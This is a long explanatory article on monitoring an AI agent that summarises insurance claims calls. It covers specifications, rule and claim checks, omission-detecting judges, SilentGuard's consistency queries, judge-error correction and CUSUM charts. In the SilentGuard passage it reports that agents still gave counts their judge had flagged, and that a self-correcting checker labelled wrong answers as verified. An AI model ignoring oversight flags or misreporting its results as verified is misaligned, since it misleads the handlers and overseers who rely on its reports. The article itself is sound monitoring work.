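A manager who worries that such a specification will be expensive and soon go stale could start small, since the cost depends on how much the first version covers. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures a good start. The insurer could begin with a single page that names the reader, the decision, the few facts that determine payment, the definition of each fact with its owner and date, and the records that settle disputes. It could add minor errors and detailed strata later. If two experts each spend ten minutes on each of 50 notes, labelling takes about 17 hours in total. By comparison, the unnoticed rule change in the invented example produces 600 extra wrong notes a month.

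A set this small can reveal a large fault in a judge but can't measure its sensitivity precisely. If a judge flags 20 of 25 wrong notes, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true value could plausibly be between about 61% and 91%.

Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team run the shared testing software while subject experts and product teams contributed most of the cases. OpenAI similarly warns against letting technical staff alone judge what serves customers. At the insurer, an engineer can maintain the software while a senior handler maintains the reference set. Each definition should belong to whoever has the power to change it, since that person knows about a change first.

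The specification is another copy of the rules, so it can become outdated in the same way as the agent's rules page. Thoughtworks proposes rerunning the relevant tests after a change to the system, a change to a definition, or an error that the tests missed. This works only if someone reports the event, which nobody did when the insurer shortened its limit. The insurer could require an update to line 4 before it issues the new rule, and have a program check every night that the limits in the specification and the agent's rules page match the rulebook.

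Thoughtworks' claim that under its system the same pattern of failure "never slips through twice" seems too optimistic. In Wu's system, a mistake turned up in eight more programs soon after it was fixed in the first.

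## Automatic checks on each summary

A nightly comparison with the rulebook can show that the agent's rules page is out of date, but not which notes are wrong. To find those, the insurer has to check each note after the agent writes it and before a handler or the payment system acts on it. A pipeline would usually start with the checks that take the least compute.

| Check | Input | Operation | Output | Typical failure |
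|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Note, transcript, business records | A program compares numbers, dates and names, and looks for empty fields and error text | Pass, or the rule that failed | Accepts a real date in the wrong place |
| Claim checking | Note, transcript, current records and rules | A model splits the note into single claims and compares each with evidence | Supported, contradicted or not found | Confirms an error that the evidence also contains |
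| Omission checking | Note, transcript, list of facts that matter | A model looks for each fact in the note | The missing facts | Misses a fact that isn't on the list |

Consider again the caller who found a leak on 3 May and rang on 17 June. Suppose she also said that the house had stood empty for ten weeks before she found the water, and that a plumber had fitted a new joint. The agent writes this note:

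> Policy 48213 has a claim for a burst kitchen pipe caused by a faulty joint. The burst pipe was found on 3 May and reported on 17 June, which was in time. There are no earlier claims.

Under the new 30-day limit the claim is late. Nobody on the call blamed the joint, and the ten weeks are missing.

### Rules

Rules are ordinary program code, so they need almost no computing power and give the same answer every time. For this note, a program looks up policy 48213 and confirms that it belongs to the caller. It converts "3 May" in the note and "the third of May" in the transcript to one format and finds that they match. It also finds that 17 June matches the phone system's log and that every compulsory field has a value.

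Language models can do worse than code at such simple tasks. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding errors planted in financial documents. In a correct sentence about a company's first-quarter report for 2025, GPT-4o marked "2025" as an impossible date. A calendar function would accept 2025 and reject a date such as 31 April.

A rule can also search for text that belongs in a log, such as "HTTP Error 400" or "timeout". It should search the model's input as well as the finished summary, because the model may rewrite an error message and leave out the error code. In Wu's system, a model turned stored error messages into a fluent report on a "platform crisis".

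Checking that a note's words and numbers appear in the transcript can miss errors in how they relate to each other. If the agent swaps the builders who drilled into a pipe with the plumbers who repaired it, the note still passes because both names are in the transcript. Swapped dates would pass too, unless another rule requires the report to come after the discovery. A strict rule would also flag some correct notes, because callers say things like "about six weeks ago", which a simple program can't match to a date.

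A program can also check the two dates against the notification limit. It flags the note if it reads the limit from the rulebook, but not if a programmer typed 60 into the code last year, because the check then uses the same outdated rule as the agent.

### Checking one claim at a time

Rule-based checks can't determine whether "caused by a faulty joint" fairly describes what the caller said, so a model splits the note into claims that each make sense alone. For example, "notified in time" becomes "the policyholder reported the leak within the notification limit". The checker then retrieves evidence for each claim and uses it to label the claim.

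| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe burst in the kitchen | The caller: "The kitchen floor was under water." | Supported |
| A faulty joint caused the burst | The caller: "The plumber fitted a new joint." | Not found |
| The caller found the leak on 3 May and reported it on 17 June | Transcript and phone log | Supported |
| There are no earlier claims | A search of the claims database returns nothing | Supported |

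A claim labelled "not found" may still be true. The joint may well have failed, but the insurer's specification requires a named source for a cause, and there is none. The label can also result from a poor search, for example if the plumber's report contains the cause but the checker never opened it.

The remaining claim, that the policyholder reported the leak in time, gets a different label with each set of evidence:

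| Evidence the checker receives | Label for "notified in time" |
|---|---|
| Transcript and phone log | Not found |
| The same, plus the agent's rules page with the 60-day limit | Supported |
| The same, plus the current rulebook with the 30-day limit | Contradicted |

With only the transcript and the phone log, the checker would label the verdict "not found" on nearly all of the 100 daily water-damage notes, right or wrong, and the staff would soon ignore it. To catch the error, the checker must fetch the limit directly from the rulebook, using the version in force on the day of the report. If it relies on the rules page saved in the agent's log, it will confirm the verdict for the same reason that the agent wrote it.

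### What models find without evidence

A simpler check is to give a strong model the finished document and ask it to find the errors. He et al. tested this on 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, from after February 2025. GPT-4o inserted errors of 15 types and reviewed them, then experts removed the unsuitable ones, leaving 4,123 errors. To score, a model had to identify the sentence containing the error and name the error's type.

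| Type of error | GPT-4o: errors found | GPT-4o: reports that were right | People: errors found | People: reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning, such as two figures that conflict | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but most of its reports were wrong. On reasoning errors, it made about two and a half wrong reports for every right one. Some of these wrong reports pointed to a real error but mislabeled it. He and colleagues counted them as wrong, though an insurer would mind the mislabeling less. They measured overall performance with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. GPT-4o had the best F1 of the models at 48%, compared with 64% for people.

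The researchers ran the GPT models in May 2025, and current models would probably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 43% when it could reason before answering and 27% when it could not. The comparison may favour GPT-4o because it wrote and screened the errors. The task was much harder on long documents. The best F1 for any model was 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and below 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. Claims notes are short, but a company that summarises long reports shouldn't expect one pass over a whole report to find most errors.

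In one planted error, a report claimed 10.9% growth in the text but showed 5.7% in a table, so a careful reader could find the conflict within the document. The insurer's timing error creates no such conflict, so even a much better model would not find it by looking for contradictions within the document.

Another approach measures how uncertain the model was when it wrote the summary. *Semantic entropy* does this by grouping several versions of a summary by meaning. If *p*ₖ is the share of versions in group *k*, then

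entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

When all versions fall into one group, the entropy is 0. That happened with nearly all the hallucinations in the finance summaries that Pawar and colleagues studied, so entropy gave almost no signal for detecting them. On GPT-5.4's summaries it reached an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. A variant that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups reached 0.75, the best of the 13 methods they tried. With an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, the same variant reached only 0.47.

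A measure based on the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words did little better, with an AUROC of 0.56. This was partly because GPT-5.4's provider reveals only the probability of the chosen word, but also because the models were often confident when they picked a wrong name or figure. The researchers' methods caught few additional errors in this collection even when they raised the limit on false alarms from 5% to 15% of correct summaries.

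### Testing the evidence itself

The checker labelled "no earlier claims" supported because a database search returned nothing. If the agent's query was faulty, repeating it would give the same faulty result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, a program that tests such results by sending the database extra queries whose answers must be consistent with each other.

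Suppose the agent asks how many water-damage claims a customer has made. If *N* is the count that the database returns, then

*N*(customer's water claims) + *N*(customer's other claims) = *N*(all of the customer's claims)

For a customer with 14 claims, 2 of them for water damage, the check is 2 + 12 = 14. If the database ignores the condition on the type of damage, it returns 14 for all three counts. Each answer looks plausible on its own, but the check fails because 14 + 14 is not 14. For lists, SilentGuard checks that every record meets the conditions, that none appears twice, and that the number of records equals the reported total. The last check would expose a claims database that starts to return only the ten newest records, provided it still reports the full total.

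Such faults are easy to find in practice. The researchers sent queries with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one query, and one count was 691 times too large.

To test how much this evidence helped, the researchers had seven open models count records in a test database with planted faults. With no protection, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. They then added a judge, with or without the results of the extra queries. In some runs the judge only advised the agent, and in others the program blocked any count the judge rejected.

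| Wrong answers in faulty runs | The judge advises | The program blocks rejected counts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The judge was almost useless without the extra queries, even when it could block a count, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. With those queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the sound ones. But when it could only advise, the agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. SilentGuard, which uses no judge and withholds a count whenever the sums don't match, left 1.7% of answers wrong. Three versions of GPT-5.6, a more capable model, gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs without protection and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard.

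The improvement came almost entirely from answers of "cannot be determined", and correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. This is reasonable for a claims note, because a handler who reads "earlier claims: not verified" can look them up. The check is also weaker on faults it wasn't designed for. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and the remaining errors came from faults that keep the sums consistent.

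The insurer has a fault of that kind. If the agent searches with the policy number in the wrong format, the database correctly returns no claims, and every sum still works out. Another simple check can catch this by confirming that the same number, in the same format, also finds the customer's policy. On nine real services with one wrong filter name in the documentation, the most useful check simply compared each request with the service's published list of permitted parameters. With that check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong, about the same as with all of SilentGuard (21.3%) and far fewer than without protection (89.8%).

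### Why judges overlook what is missing

None of these checks has detected that the note omits the ten weeks in an empty house. A judge model given the full transcript and note could in principle detect the omission, and many companies would expect it to.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well LLM judges detect errors in notes of medical consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript and corrected a clinician's note to match the list. Then they made a flawed copy by removing, adding or altering one fact. This gave 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so that 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

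They also tested the judge they use in their own commercial evaluations. Its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", which could by itself explain why it ignored omissions, so they tried three wordings.

| Wording | Score on pairs | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As used, with the line | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
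| Instruction to report omissions added | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line didn't help. Adding an explicit instruction did, but the judge still missed three quarters of the flawed notes and flagged one in eight of the complete ones. The original wording scored 0.886 on added or altered facts. Neither asking eight times and combining the answers nor using a program to search for a better prompt produced a judge that detected enough flaws to be useful while raising few false alarms.

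Fox and colleagues attribute the result to how these models process text. A model relates each piece of text to other pieces, so it can compare an invented symptom in the note with the transcript. A missing symptom leaves nothing in the note to compare. "Is anything missing?" is therefore a much vaguer question for a model than "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?", even though a person might consider them the same question.

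The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the vague question with specific ones. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation. Another step removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the rest by importance. The checker then records whether each fact is in the note. On a subset of 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact produced most of the gain, raising the score to 0.786 in a simpler version of the pipeline without the grading.

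The way the program combines the verdicts also affects how many flawed notes it catches. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9%, so a threshold on this percentage hardly separates them. The researchers instead flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. At the same rate of false alarms (2.1%), this rule caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while the threshold caught 7.6%.

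On the full set, the pipeline with this rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, but only when the model could reason before answering. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a score, so a reviewer has to reread the transcript to find what is missing. Neither is good enough to replace human review. Both also did badly when the main statement of a fact was missing but another part of the note repeated it. Of these 57 cases, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four.

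Results were less clear-cut when the researchers ran both methods, with the same settings, on 261 real notes from commercial AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which reviewers had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold to the real notes, it flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. An insurer would have to make the same adjustment on its own notes before trusting such figures.

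The importance grades also need checking against what matters to the business. A physician on the research team graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical, without seeing its grades, and agreed on one. After looking at the context, the physician agreed on six and considered all ten medically relevant.

The insurer can avoid part of this problem because its specification already lists the facts that decide a claim. The specification requires the note to say how long the home stood empty "if it did", so a blank field passes the rule check. If the field is compulsory and offers "not mentioned" as a value, the agent can't leave it blank. When the agent enters "not mentioned", the checker can compare that statement with the transcript, find the ten weeks, and label the statement as contradicted.

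### Learning which facts matter

A fixed list can't contain everything a handler might need. Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to learn what matters from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were common. Their data was 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital stays. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each sentence by whether the doctor's summary stated its content, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences a doctor would cover.

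For a new summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one, and the system reports any that are missing. In the review of 25 hospital stays, two doctors also assessed suggestions from a second system, which was identical except that a language model judged the importance of every sentence. The doctors didn't know which system had made each suggestion. Each system contributed its ten highest-ranked suggestions per summary.

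| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Language model judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one doctor | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both doctors | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The size of the difference is surprising, because the two were almost equally good at predicting what doctors would include. Their top 100 sentences contained 52.2% and 51.9% of the sentences that the doctors' summaries covered. With only 25 stays and two doctors, the true advantage could be smaller. OmitEHR could also miss many omissions, because about half of the relevant sentences were outside the top 100, though another sentence often repeats the same fact.

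The training labels are another weak point. GPT-5-mini agreed less with each of two doctors (kappa of 0.41 and 0.45) than the doctors agreed with each other (0.65).

An insurer with years of handwritten claims notes could use the same method. The model would learn that handlers usually record the age of a roof and rarely record the caller's holiday plans. It would also learn priorities that may be out of date. If the insurer added an exclusion for empty homes this spring, few old notes would mention them, and the model would rank the ten weeks too low. The specification has to cover whatever has changed since the handlers wrote the notes.

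Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid searching the summary altogether. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, changes a fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely. For the insurer, it would replace "ten weeks" in the transcript with "two weeks". If the note says that the house stood empty for ten weeks, a language model should now consider the note a less probable summary. If the note doesn't mention it, the change should make little difference. With *X* as the original transcript, *X*′ as the altered one and *S* as the note, the measure is

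Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of the note. A small Δ suggests an omission.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one complete version and one that lacked a chosen fact. When it averaged over up to three replacements for each fact, the method reached an AUROC of 0.764–0.825 with four open models, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared the texts. But much of the signal depends on how the fact is worded. Rewording it without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities, and when the researchers subtracted that effect from the version with a single replacement, its AUROC fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624, with four fewer pairs.

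COVERAGE-TRACE also requires someone to name the fact in advance, and a model that provides the probability of text it did not write. An insurer that can name the fact could simply ask a model whether the note contains it. A similar approach scored only 0.622 in the same test, but it used small models, so a stronger one might do better. For now, COVERAGE-TRACE is more useful as a research tool than as a daily check.

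### Cost, delay and what runs on every note

The published prices give a rough idea of what omission checks cost. The last column assumes the insurer's 1,000 notes a day.

| Check | Cost per summary | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary judge call (Fox and colleagues) | $0.005 | $5 |
| One call that lists the facts and checks them | $0.046 | $46 |
| Full pipeline with graded facts | $0.45 | $450 |
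| OmitEHR | $0.03–0.13 | $30–130 |

The cost of the full pipeline drops to $0.14 when several notes come from the same consultation, because they share the list of facts. OmitEHR is 5.6 to 6.7 times cheaper than having a language model judge every sentence, and it takes 18 to 20 seconds per summary. Its language-model cost doesn't grow with the length of the record, because it always checks 100 sentences. These prices are for medical records and would differ for claims calls.

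Staff time could easily cost more than the models. The single long prompt would raise false alarms on 6.2% of the 980 correct notes, or about 61 a day, which would take five hours to review at five minutes each. At the 44.2% rate measured on real notes before the adjustment, it would raise about 433, which would take 36 hours. The full pipeline costs ten times as much to run, but at a 2.7% rate it would raise only about 26 false alarms, and each comes with the fact that the reviewer should look for.

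On every note, the insurer can run the rules and use claim checks on the few statements that decide payment: the verdict on timing, the cover and the earlier claims. It should also ask a specific question about each required fact for every note. The search for other missing facts can run on a random sample and on expensive claims. A delay of 20 seconds hardly matters if a handler opens the note an hour later. If the payment system reads the note directly, it should wait for the checks on timing and cover, because no person will see the note before the money goes out.

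Each check also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. SilentGuard withholds a result when the failure proves that something is wrong, and only adds a warning when the check might be mistaken. Likewise, the insurer's program should remove "notified in time" when the dates and the rulebook contradict it, and send the claim to a handler. "Caused by a faulty joint" can stay in the note, marked as unconfirmed.

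SilentGuard tested a version of the checker that corrected the note itself by calculating a replacement for each suspect count. In 216 tasks covering the six new kinds of fault, this version gave more correct answers than withholding did (79 against 41), but also more wrong ones (102 against 53). It marked 49 of its wrong replacements as verified, and a handler would have had no way to tell them from the correct ones.

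## Detecting a rise in the error rate

Checks on single notes can stop some errors before a handler acts on them, but they don't show whether the agent has become worse. To find out, the insurer has to compare counts over time, such as the number of notes the judge flags each day or the number of errors experts find in a sample. Both counts vary by chance, and the judge's mistakes also affect its count.

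### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The insurer's judge, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, flags 6.5% of notes before the rule change and 8.0% afterwards, provided it can recognise the new error. Since the flag rate depends on the material-error rate in a known way, the insurer can work backwards from one to the other:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

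Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled set. A flag rate of 8.0% gives an estimated error rate of (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, and a flag rate of 6.5% gives 2%. Both match the true rates in the example.

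When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the insurer had measured the specificity as 94% instead of 95%, the formula would correct the 6.5% to 0.7%. At 96% it would give 3.3%, and at 93% it would give a negative error rate. Experts would have to label about 1,800 correct notes to measure a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point. But a constant mistake in the specificity largely cancels out when the insurer compares two periods. With the wrong figure of 94%, the corrected rate rises from 0.7% to 2.7%. Both rates are too low, but the increase of two percentage points is about right.

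According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation in the flag rate. For the insurer's judge, the denominator is 0.75, so an uncertainty of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes 1.3 points in the corrected rate. For the judge that Fox and colleagues instructed to report omissions, the denominator is 0.135, and the same uncertainty becomes more than seven points.

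The correction fails when the judge cannot detect the new error. The flag rate then stays at 6.5%, so the corrected rate remains 2%, although the true rate is 4%. The formula would give 4% if it used the judge's current sensitivity of 42.5%. However, the insurer can only learn that sensitivity by having experts label notes written after the change, and those labels would reveal the new error directly.

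Published uses of the correction depend on the same assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on 164 labelled pairs, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two human-written comments, and the study says it is plausible but untested that the judge's error rates carry over to such pairs.

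*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the judge found no errors in a batch from deployed agents that handle transactions. If the judge never raises false alarms, the formula reduces to the flag rate divided by the sensitivity, so a flag rate of zero gives an estimate of zero whatever the sensitivity. The paper concludes that a 0% rate from a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

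A different estimator starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. It is known as PPI++, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* writes it as

true rate = error rate in the labelled sample + *w* × (flag rate on all notes − flag rate on the sample)

where *w* is a weight chosen to make the estimate as steady as possible. Suppose experts label 1,000 random notes after the rule change and find 40 wrong, or 4%. The judge flagged 7.0% of those notes but 6.5% of all notes, so the sample probably contains slightly more errors than usual. With a weight of 0.25, the estimate is 4% − 0.125%, or about 3.9%. Even a judge that cannot see the new error does little harm here, because the experts have already counted it. The drawback is that the experts have to keep labelling new notes, whereas the insurer can reuse old labels for the first correction as long as the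 judge's error rates stay the same.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose experts review 50 random notes a day. This section assumes that they make no mistakes, and the next covers how they label the notes and what they miss. They find an average of one wrong note a day before the rule change and two a day afterwards. A single day's count is weak evidence of the rise, because they still find no wrong notes on about one day in seven after the change, and they find two or more on about one day in four before it.

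In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart proposed charts for detecting this kind of problem in factories. They raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. The charts are simple, but they use only the latest measurement, so they can be slow to detect a small shift. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up evidence across measurements.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the advantage with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of the usual random variation. A person looking at a plot of the data would not notice the shift, but a CUSUM chart detected it after 60 measurements. Halving the alarm threshold would have sped up detection but also set off a false alarm long before the shift. Every method for detecting change involves this trade-off between speed and false alarms.

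For the insurer's chart, let λ0 be the number of errors the experts expect to find each day before a change, and λ1 the number after it. If they find *x* errors on a given day, the evidence from that day is

*x* · ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)

This log-likelihood ratio compares how probable the day's count would be with an average of λ1 and with an average of λ0. It assumes that errors are rare and independent, so their daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The formula applies to any count of this kind. *Rate and Temporal Coding Mechanisms in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, for instance, uses it to detect when a neuron starts to fire more often.

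With λ0 = 1 and λ1 = 2, a day without errors counts as −1, a day with one error as −0.31, a day with two as +0.39 and a day with three as +1.08. The insurer adds each day's value to the running sum, resets the sum to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold.

The reset is essential because the evidence averages −0.31 a day while nothing is wrong. Without the reset, the sum would be about −31 after 100 good days. If the error rate then doubled, the sum would need 80 days just to get back to zero.

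After the rule change, the evidence averages 2 × 0.69 − 1, or +0.39 a day, so with a threshold of 4.6 the alarm comes after about 4.6 / 0.39 = 12 days. A threshold this high limits false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that with a threshold of *b*, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^*b*, which is about 100 days when *b* is 4.6.

### Why a small stratum can give a faster alarm

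Twelve days is a long time when the agent writes 20 extra wrong notes a day. The insurer can detect the rise sooner with the same 50 daily reviews by keeping a separate chart for each type of claim. On average, five of the 50 notes concern water damage. The experts expect 0.1 errors a day among these before the rule change and 1.1 after it. The evidence from each day is *x* · ln(11) − 1, which is −1.0 with no errors, +1.4 with one error and +3.8 with two. In the following invented run, the rule changes on day 5.

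| Day | Wrong notes among 5 | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2 | +3.8 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 0 | −1.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2 | +3.8 | 8.0 (alarm) |

The alarm threshold here is 6.9 because the insurer watches ten strata. Ten charts that each average one false alarm every 100 days would together produce one every ten days. Since e^6.9 is about 1,000, this threshold limits each chart to at most one false alarm every 1,000 days on average, and all ten together to about one every 100 days.

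The stratum's chart detects the problem about three times as fast as the pooled chart, despite its higher threshold, because the error rate in the stratum rises from 2% to 22%. In the pooled sample, the new errors are mixed with ordinary errors from every other type of claim.

| Notes reviewed each day | Errors expected before and after | Evidence per day | Threshold | Days to alarm | Extra wrong notes by then |
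|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of all types | 1 and 2 | 0.39 | 4.6 | 12 | 240 |
| The 5 on water damage | 0.1 and 1.1 | 1.64 | 6.9 | 4 | 80 |
| 25 on water damage | 0.5 and 5.5 | 8.19 | 6.9 | 1 | 20 |

All the delays are approximate averages. The pooled alarm could easily come within a week or take more than three, because the daily counts vary so much.

In the last row, the insurer must use half of its reviews on water damage, which makes sense if someone has just announced a new rule for water damage. If nobody has, the insurer can use the charts to choose what to review. Halme and Koivunen describe a method for an observer who can watch only one stream of data at a time. The observer stays with a stream until its sum either returns to zero or sets off an alarm, and then moves to the next. Under certain assumptions, this is close to the best possible strategy when false alarms have to be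 very rare.

The insurer could adapt the idea by spreading 25 reviews across all ten strata and giving the other 25 to the stratum with the highest sum. The experts would find the first new error among the water-damage notes after about two days, and many of the next day's extra reviews would probably go to water damage. This could raise an alarm in roughly three days without advance warning. Each day's λ0 and λ1 have to match the number of notes the experts reviewed that day.

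The pooled chart is still needed alongside the charts for single strata, because it can detect a small rise that affects every stratum. If a new version from the model's supplier doubled the error rate everywhere, from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in the water-damage sample would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2 a day. The evidence on that chart would still average less than zero (0.2 × 2.4 − 1 = −0.52). The pooled chart would detect the change in about 12 days. In simulations with 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that the fastest methods for detecting a change in one stream lost their advantage as the change spread to more streams, while another method became increasingly effective. They suggest running two kinds of method in parallel.

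### Choosing the size of the rise and the baseline

The insurer has to choose λ1 before it knows what will go wrong, so it could not have known to use the example's 1.1, which is the true value after the change. With λ1 = 0.5, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%, the chart would take about five days to detect the rule change instead of four. But it would detect a rise to 10% in about 17 days instead of 35. A moderately low guess is therefore safer than a high one. To avoid relying on a single guess, the insurer could run several charts with different values of λ1, or estimate λ1 from recent data, as some of the methods in Halme and Koivunen's survey do.

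The baseline λ0 is also an estimate, and a poor one when errors are rare. In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) simulated charts with baselines estimated from past counts. With a true baseline of 0.1, as in the water-damage sample, even 1,000 past periods were not enough to make the false-alarm rate predictable. Across estimated baselines, the average time between false alarms had a standard deviation of 44% of its mean. The insurer would need almost three years to collect 1,000 daily counts.

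Suppose the experts reviewed 250 of the insurer's water-damage notes over 50 days and found five errors. That gives the correct baseline of 0.1 errors a day, but the data would also be compatible with a true rate of 0.21. At that rate, a threshold of 6.9 would guarantee an average of only about 36 days between false alarms instead of 1,000.

Heidema and colleagues propose setting the threshold as if the baseline were at the upper end of its plausible range. For the insurer, this gives a threshold of about 13 and doubles the delay from four days to eight. They tested the approach on cases of chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, among travellers returning from 86 countries between 2017 and 2023. The unadjusted charts raised 26 alarms, 12 of them false. The adjusted charts raised ten, only one of them false, but they also raised five fewer correct alarms. The researchers counted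 an alarm as false when they found no published report of an outbreak, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

A chart tuned on one system may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules to detect declines in answer quality in long conversations with GPT-4o mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns, a chart based on one quality measure detected the decline in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another measure detected 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without a decline.

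In the same study's first experiment, answers got worse from the first turn, so the data that defined normal behaviour already included the decline. The best detector found the later change in only 6.7% of cases. Similarly, the baseline for the insurer's charts includes the 2% of notes that were wrong from the start, so the charts can show a rise above 2% but not whether 2% is acceptable.

The calculations also assume that errors occur independently. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed models, including their error rates for subgroups, much as factories monitor production, but warns that successive interactions often depend on each other. At the insurer, one rearranged report form could cause six errors in an afternoon and might trigger an alarm, even if the fault disappears the next day. The alarm would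 help staff find the problem with the form, but it would not be good evidence of a lasting rise in the error rate.

### Looking at the results every day

The insurer needs a special chart because an ordinary statistical test of whether this week's error rate is higher than last month's raises too many false alarms when repeated. At the usual 5% level, a single test at a time fixed in advance has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the insurer tests new data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 51% (1 − 0.95^14) after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that such a test, repeated on an endless stream, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes.

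A CUSUM chart also raises false alarms eventually, but the insurer can set how often they occur. An *e-process* gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The insurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it each day by a factor that depends on that day's errors. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often anyone checks it or when they stop.

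The log-likelihood ratio provides such a bet. For the five water-damage notes, a day without errors multiplies the stake by 0.37, and a day with one error multiplies it by about 4. If the error rate is still 2%, these factors and the rarer, larger ones average exactly 1. The CUSUM chart adds the logarithms of these factors, which is equivalent to multiplying them, but it doesn't let the sum fall below zero. Whenever it would, the insurer in effect gets a new stake of 1 for free. A threshold of 4.6, the logarithm of 100, therefore guarantees only an average of at least 100 days between false alarms on a CUSUM chart. With an e-process, which has no such floor, the same threshold guarantees a 99% chance of never having a false alarm.

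Without a free new stake, an e-process can lose so much during a long quiet period that it is slow to detect a later change. Some versions reduce this problem by making smaller bets, or none, while the evidence points the other way. Farran's e-process, which monitors whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens, detected changes about as reliably as the best alternatives on a standard set of simulated data. But it took much longer when the change affected only part of the data, as the insurer's rule change does.

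### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

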